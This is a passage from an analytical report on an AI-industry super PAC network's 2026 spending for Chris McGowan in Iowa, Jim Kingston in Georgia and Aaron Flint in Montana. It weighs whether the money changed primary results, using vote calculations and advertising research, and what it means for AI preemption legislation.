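McGowan's lack of a primary opponent was public before the Fox article. On the day filing closed, KWIT's *Republicans Carlin and McGowan of Sioux City running for 2026 federal office* (2026) reported that no other Republican was running against him. The following week, the Iowa Secretary of State's office released its list of accepted candidates. Wilson, in *McGowan is Only Republican Left in 4th District Primary*, counted his unopposed run among the list's "few surprises". The state was due to publish a final version, after any withdrawals and objections, on 31 March, six days before the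 Fox article.

McGowan won his nomination unopposed on 2 June. Iowa's two contested Republican House primaries in 2026 were in the 1st and 2nd districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Five U.S. House primaries are contested in Iowa this year* (2026).

The mistake most likely came from an old candidate list. In late February, Ballotpedia's *Chris McGowan* still listed Rhodes and Schlaefer in the Republican primary, along with Feenstra, who was by then running for governor. Anyone who relied on a page like that in April would have thought McGowan had opponents. It is unclear whether the reporters made the error themselves or took it from Leading the Future.

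The article's suggestion that outside money could decide the primary is wrong, since McGowan needed only one vote to win. The sentence can still be defended if "faced" covers the whole campaign, because McGowan did face challengers in 2025.

### McGowan on AI and data centres

Data centres came up in McGowan's general election campaign. The *Media Coverage* page on his website, McGowan for Iowa, links to a KCCI television report headlined "Dawson, McGowan debate Iran war, tariffs and data centers". His position on data centres seems to have attracted much less attention than Aaron Flint's did in Montana.

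As with Kingston and Flint, the evidence that McGowan supports a national AI framework is mainly Zac Moffatt's word, but McGowan's career makes the claim believable. The head of a chamber of commerce spends much of his time trying to attract investment and hearing employers complain about rules. Rick Allely, a colleague in economic development, said in an endorsement on the campaign's website that McGowan had negotiated deals worth "billions in capital investment". Someone with that background would probably be sympathetic to a technology company that wanted to build in Iowa.

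But a pro-business candidate does not necessarily support preemption. A conservative who wants a smaller federal government could reasonably object to Congress overriding laws passed by Iowa's Republican legislature, and some Republicans in Congress had already opposed preemption. The endorsements from Trump and the House leadership praise McGowan's military service, business experience and loyalty to the "America First" agenda, but don't mention AI.

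McGowan's best-documented debate with Dave Dawson, the Democratic nominee, was mostly about the cost of living. They met in Sioux City on 30 September, and both had agreed to keep the campaign civil. McGowan argued that producing more energy at home would lower fuel prices and therefore grocery prices, according to Times Republican's *Chris McGowan, Dave Dawson share plans to lower fuel costs* (2026). He also wanted to complete the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

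### What American Mission's money bought

Nobody has published what American Mission's $34,665 for McGowan paid for, but one mailing is a reasonable guess, based on the group's mail costs in Montana. The sum was about a tenth of what McGowan's campaign had in the bank at the start of the year, and far too small for a serious television campaign across the district's 36 counties.

Leading the Future is not known to have explained why it spent so little. The most likely reason is that McGowan had no primary opponent, so advertising could not improve his chances of winning the nomination. Forecasters also gave Dawson almost no chance in November. A related possibility is that the network thought the Georgia and Montana races needed the money more.

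It is unclear why the network included McGowan in a pledge made 24 days after filing had closed. It may have planned the spending in February or early March, when he still had opponents, and not revised the announcement. The final split fits this explanation quite well. McGowan received about $465,000 less than an equal third of the $1.5 million, and Kingston received about $460,000 more. The network may have moved nearly all of McGowan's share to Georgia once it noticed he was unopposed. But it never said it would divide the money equally, so the match could be a coincidence.

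It is also possible that the network never meant to spend much in Iowa. Naming McGowan cost it almost nothing and linked it to someone nearly certain to be in Congress by January. Naming him early might earn some goodwill from a new member and would add an easy win to the network's record.

### The November result

Dawson, a former prosecutor and state legislator from Lawton, won the three-way Democratic primary with 39.0%, above Iowa's 35% threshold. He said he had held town halls in all 36 of the district's counties. Forecasters still rated the seat Solid Republican in the autumn.

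McGowan won by 178,960 votes (59.0%) to 124,128 (40.9%). Belin (2026), in *Takeaways from Iowa's 2026 statewide election results by U.S. House district*, calculated these figures from the certified county results.

The 18-point margin was just over half of Feenstra's 34-point margin in 2024. Belin called the result an impressive showing by Dawson and attributed it partly to McGowan, whose campaign had shown few signs of activity. She also pointed to strong Democratic organising and weak Republican turnout in the district.

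McGowan's campaign is probably the least important of those factors. Every Republican running statewide won the 4th District, but none came close to the party's 30-point margins there two years earlier. Lahn, the Republican nominee for governor, won it by less than nine points and received about 9,600 fewer votes than McGowan. Lahn faced an unusually popular Democrat, Rob Sand, so the comparison somewhat overstates McGowan's strength. Still, it is hard to blame a quiet House campaign for a decline across the whole Republican ticket.

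"Reliably Republican" was an accurate description of this district. If the Republican margin had fallen as much as it did in Georgia's 1st District, McGowan would still have won by 13 points. About 15% of his voters would have had to switch to Dawson to change the result, compared with fewer than 3% of Kingston's.

Republicans had held all four of Iowa's House seats before the election. They lost the other three.

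| Iowa district | Republican | Democrat | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Mariannette Miller-Meeks, 43.4% | Christina Bohannan, 53.0% | Democrat by 9.6 points |
| 2nd | Joe Mitchell, 45.5% | Lindsay James, 49.5% | Democrat by 4.0 points |
| 3rd | Zach Nunn, 46.2% | Sarah Trone Garriott, 53.5% | Democrat by 7.3 points |
| 4th | Chris McGowan, 59.0% | Dave Dawson, 40.9% | Republican by 18.1 points |

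Two of the three losing Republicans, Miller-Meeks and Nunn, were incumbents. McGowan had never served in Congress but won easily, because his party could lose 16 points of its lead in his district and still have a large one.

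## Whether the spending changed the results

Fox News (2026) reported soon after Georgia's May primary that Leading the Future was counting the state among its victories, along with North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Jim Kingston won in Georgia after American Mission spent almost $1 million to support him. But he might have won anyway, so his victory alone is weak evidence for Fox News's suggestion in April that outside money "could prove decisive".

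### Backing front-runners

A high win rate is weak evidence of influence when a group backs front-runners. If a super PAC supports 26 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning their primaries, and its advertising has no effect, about 25 should still win on average. At least 25 will win roughly six times out of ten. If each candidate's chance is only 90%, at least 25 will still win about one time in four.

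By July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 races and lost one. Nobody knows how likely they were to win without its help, so its spending may have had a large effect or none.

Leading the Future's choices after the Georgia primary suggest that many of the candidates it backed had a high chance of winning. In May it pledged $2 million for three Republican Senate candidates: Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Trump had endorsed all three, and Fox News described Letlow and Hern as front-runners. The network also backed Jay Obernolte, a sitting congressman who was about to circulate a draft bill on preemption.

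A super PAC's win rate can depend heavily on which races it chooses. The spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed success in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

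White calls this a "back the winners" strategy that pads the win rate. That seems right, but the lower figure doesn't measure influence either. A group that raised underdogs' chances from 20% to 40% would achieve a lot and still lose most of its races. Judging what the money did requires an estimate of how the candidates would have done without it.

### One poll in Montana

Polls from before and after the advertising could give a rough estimate of its effect. But there seems to be no public poll of the Republican primary in Georgia's 1st District, and the best Montana poll is hard to interpret.

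Rutgers University's Eagleton Institute surveyed 815 registered voters across Montana for Montana Free Press in late April and early May. Among Republicans, 41% had a favourable view of Christi Jacobsen, 40% of Aaron Flint and 29% of Al Olszewski (Lutey, 2026, *Poll finds Jacobsen, Busse most favorable in Montana's Western District primaries*). Less than four weeks after the poll closed, Flint beat Jacobsen by 27 points. American Mission sent all three of its May mailings in that period, so they may have helped him.

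However, the poll measured whom people liked, not how they planned to vote. A Republican could easily like both candidates and then vote for the one Trump had endorsed, and 55% of the state's Republican voters said Trump's endorsement made them more likely to support a candidate. The margin of error was 6.2 points for the western district as a whole and must have been larger for its Republicans alone. American Mission had also made its first and largest payment for Flint on 23 April, before the interviews began, so the poll may already reflect some of the spending.

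Sam Forstag beat Ryan Busse in the Democratic primary on 2 June without any help from American Mission, even though 75% of Democrats in the same poll had a favourable view of Busse and only 55% had one of Forstag. So a candidate could do far better than these ratings implied for reasons unrelated to AI money. Forstag had spent more than any other candidate, so campaign money in general may have mattered in the district, but one case can't establish that.

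### Research on campaign advertising

The polls leave open whether the spending changed the results, but experiments in other elections have tested whether campaign contact changes votes. The best-known summary, Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a random group of voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect in general elections is zero. Most voters in those elections already have a party, and leaflets rarely change which one they support.

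Researchers who study campaign experiments see more room for persuasion in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose. That favours the Leading the Future network's strategy of spending early. But few of the experiments tested television, which probably took most of American Mission's money in Georgia.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw analysed results from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. One of their methods compares neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising. They found that advertising won votes at every level, and that its effects were much larger in contests for lower offices than in presidential elections. It worked mainly by changing people's minds, not by getting more of a candidate's supporters to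 vote. These were general elections, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to a House primary.

Two experiments give a better idea of how large the effect could be. In 2006 Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign to randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different television markets. Their paper, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), found that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points in the week it ran, but the gain faded very quickly.

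Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found much smaller effects in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. They ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which people watched randomly chosen advertisements. Watching one moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and effects were small in both the primaries and the general election. But the candidates were already famous, and people in a district with a $1 million campaign may see the same advertisement many times.

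None of these studies measured a super PAC's television campaign in a House primary. Together they suggest an effect between almost nothing and a few points, with larger effects where voters know little about the candidates and only one side can afford much advertising. Georgia's 1st District fits that description quite well, except that many voters already knew the Kingston name.

### The votes that kept Kingston out of a runoff

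Kingston's certified 37,025 votes put him 1,679 above 35,346, which was half of all the votes cast and would have meant a runoff.

The simplest assumption is that the advertisements did not change who voted and only moved some voters from a rival to Kingston. If *x* is the net number who moved, he would have received 37,025 − *x* votes without American Mission's advertisements. He would then have faced a runoff if *x* was at least 1,679, which is 2.4% of everyone who voted.

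But the advertisements could only win over people who would otherwise have voted for another candidate. At the threshold, there would have been 35,346 such voters, and American Mission would have had to persuade about one in 21 of them. If its advertisements reached only 70% of those voters, it would have had to persuade about one in 15 of those it reached. Either way, the $960,428 campaign would have cost about $572 for each vote it changed.

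The advertisements might instead have brought out Kingston supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Each extra supporter adds to the total vote as well as to Kingston's, so the number needed doubles to 3,358, or 9% of his votes. Because Sides and colleagues found that advertising works mainly by persuasion, the first calculation is probably closer to what happened.

A shift of 2.4 points is larger than the effect Coppock and colleagues measured from a single viewing of an advertisement, and about half the effect of the heaviest advertising in Texas. American Mission spent more than Kingston's own campaign had spent by late April, and his rivals had little money to respond. It is therefore quite plausible that the advertisements spared him a runoff.

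The calculation assumes nothing else would have changed, which is doubtful. By 29 April, Kingston's campaign had raised about $950,000 more than it had spent. Without American Mission's spending, the campaign could have bought more advertising itself, so the super PAC may have partly replaced money the campaign would otherwise have spent.

Trump's endorsement is the main rival explanation for Kingston's win. It came three days before American Mission's first payment, and Cook Political Report's *Georgia GA-01 House 2026* (2026) judged that it "appeared to be the boost" Kingston needed to avoid a runoff. Club for Growth, whose super PACs had also spent money on the race, celebrated his win too. The endorsement and each group's spending could all have been decisive. For example, if the endorsement was worth eight points and American Mission's advertising three, Kingston needed both to get past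 50%. The advertisements may also have worked mostly by publicizing the endorsement.

The money is much less likely to have decided the nomination, because Kingston would have been the strong favourite in a runoff. It is even less likely to have decided the nomination in Montana. For Jacobsen to finish first, 11,147 of Flint's voters would have had to choose her instead, which is 13.6% of everyone who voted in the Republican primary. That effect would be far larger than any in the research above. In Iowa, Chris McGowan had no primary opponent.

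### What Kingston and McGowan can do about AI law

Kingston and McGowan will enter the House in January as new members of the minority party. Democrats will control its schedule and chair its committees, so neither man will have much say over which AI bills come to a vote.

Neither seems to have a committee assignment yet, which is normal in early December. The Energy and Commerce Committee would be the most useful to the network because it handles much of the House's technology legislation, but it seldom takes first-term members.

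Neither of them appears to have publicly committed to a national framework, and a member who promised to support one could still vote for either side's version. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), the network's co-leader Josh Vlasto said that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" but denied that it is against state laws. He pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which came after the governor had secured changes that weakened the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. Brad Carson of Public First Action accepts that federal law could override state laws if it dealt with the problems comprehensively.

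American Mission's spending also might not have changed any votes on AI, even if it had decided Kingston's primary, because other Republicans might have voted the same way. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". A newcomer who follows the party's leaders will probably vote for preemption whether or not an AI super PAC helped elect them. All of Kingston's primary rivals promised to advance the agenda of a president who also wants preemption.

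That argument has limits because some Republicans helped defeat earlier attempts at preemption. In Georgia, Kandiss Taylor's hostility to data centres and Silicon Valley money might have made her another doubtful vote. But two members out of 435 can only decide a very close vote. If Democrats pass stricter rules and Trump vetoes them, Kingston and McGowan could help uphold the veto, which takes just over a third of either chamber. Republicans will probably have enough votes without them.

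### The case for a long-term bench

Zac Moffatt said in May that the network wanted to "cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress", and that building the coalition early was critical. On this view, newcomers are worth supporting even if they have no power in the next Congress, because some of them will chair committees when their party is back in the majority.

McGowan fits this plan best because his seat is the safest. Kingston could also have a long career, but he will have to defend a seat he narrowly won. Flint did not win a seat.

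The best precedent is the cryptocurrency industry's spending through Fairshake, which spent heavily on candidates of both parties in 2024. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to assets such as the dollar, and made progress on a broader bill that the industry wanted. But a president who strongly supported cryptocurrency took office at the same time, so Fairshake was not solely responsible.

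The November results also showed how quickly a wave election can shrink such a group. Most Republicans whom either side's AI super PACs had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication as AI "boosters".

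That last figure would be evidence that voters punished support for AI only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress tended to be boosters of data centres anyway, and a bad year for the party would have unseated many of them whatever they thought about AI.

### Access and deterrence

QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by the organisers of a boycott of ChatGPT, says Leading the Future's primary goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means". That overstates the goal, since the network supported the final RAISE Act, but the network may still be paying for influence over the details of regulation. The campaign has brought together more than 50 organisations to urge politicians to reject the network's money, and Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan have signed its pledge.

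There is good evidence that political money buys access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman reported an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors. The experiment involved ordinary donors and measured meetings, not votes, so it can't show that Kingston or McGowan will do what the network wants, but it does make it likely that they will listen.

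Campaign spending could also work by frightening politicians it didn't target. The Argument, an online magazine, describes this as the theory of the super PAC Fairshake, which spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter. Both lost, and other candidates probably became wary of proposing rules for cryptocurrency. If so, a super PAC's win rate could badly understate its influence, because that rate doesn't include the bills legislators decide not to write.

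American Mission spent only in support of candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, so its spending there is a poor example of deterrence. The main test of deterrence on AI was Leading the Future's $8 million campaign against Alex Bores in New York. Bores lost narrowly, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law. A person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in that way, according to a news report hosted by the advocacy group Encode. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced", and that the spending had made AI a more visible issue.

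The cryptocurrency precedent has also weakened, because Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won despite $64 million in spending by the industry. White argues that Fairshake's leverage depended on legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to fear it. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to fund two more campaigns the size of the one it ran against Bores.
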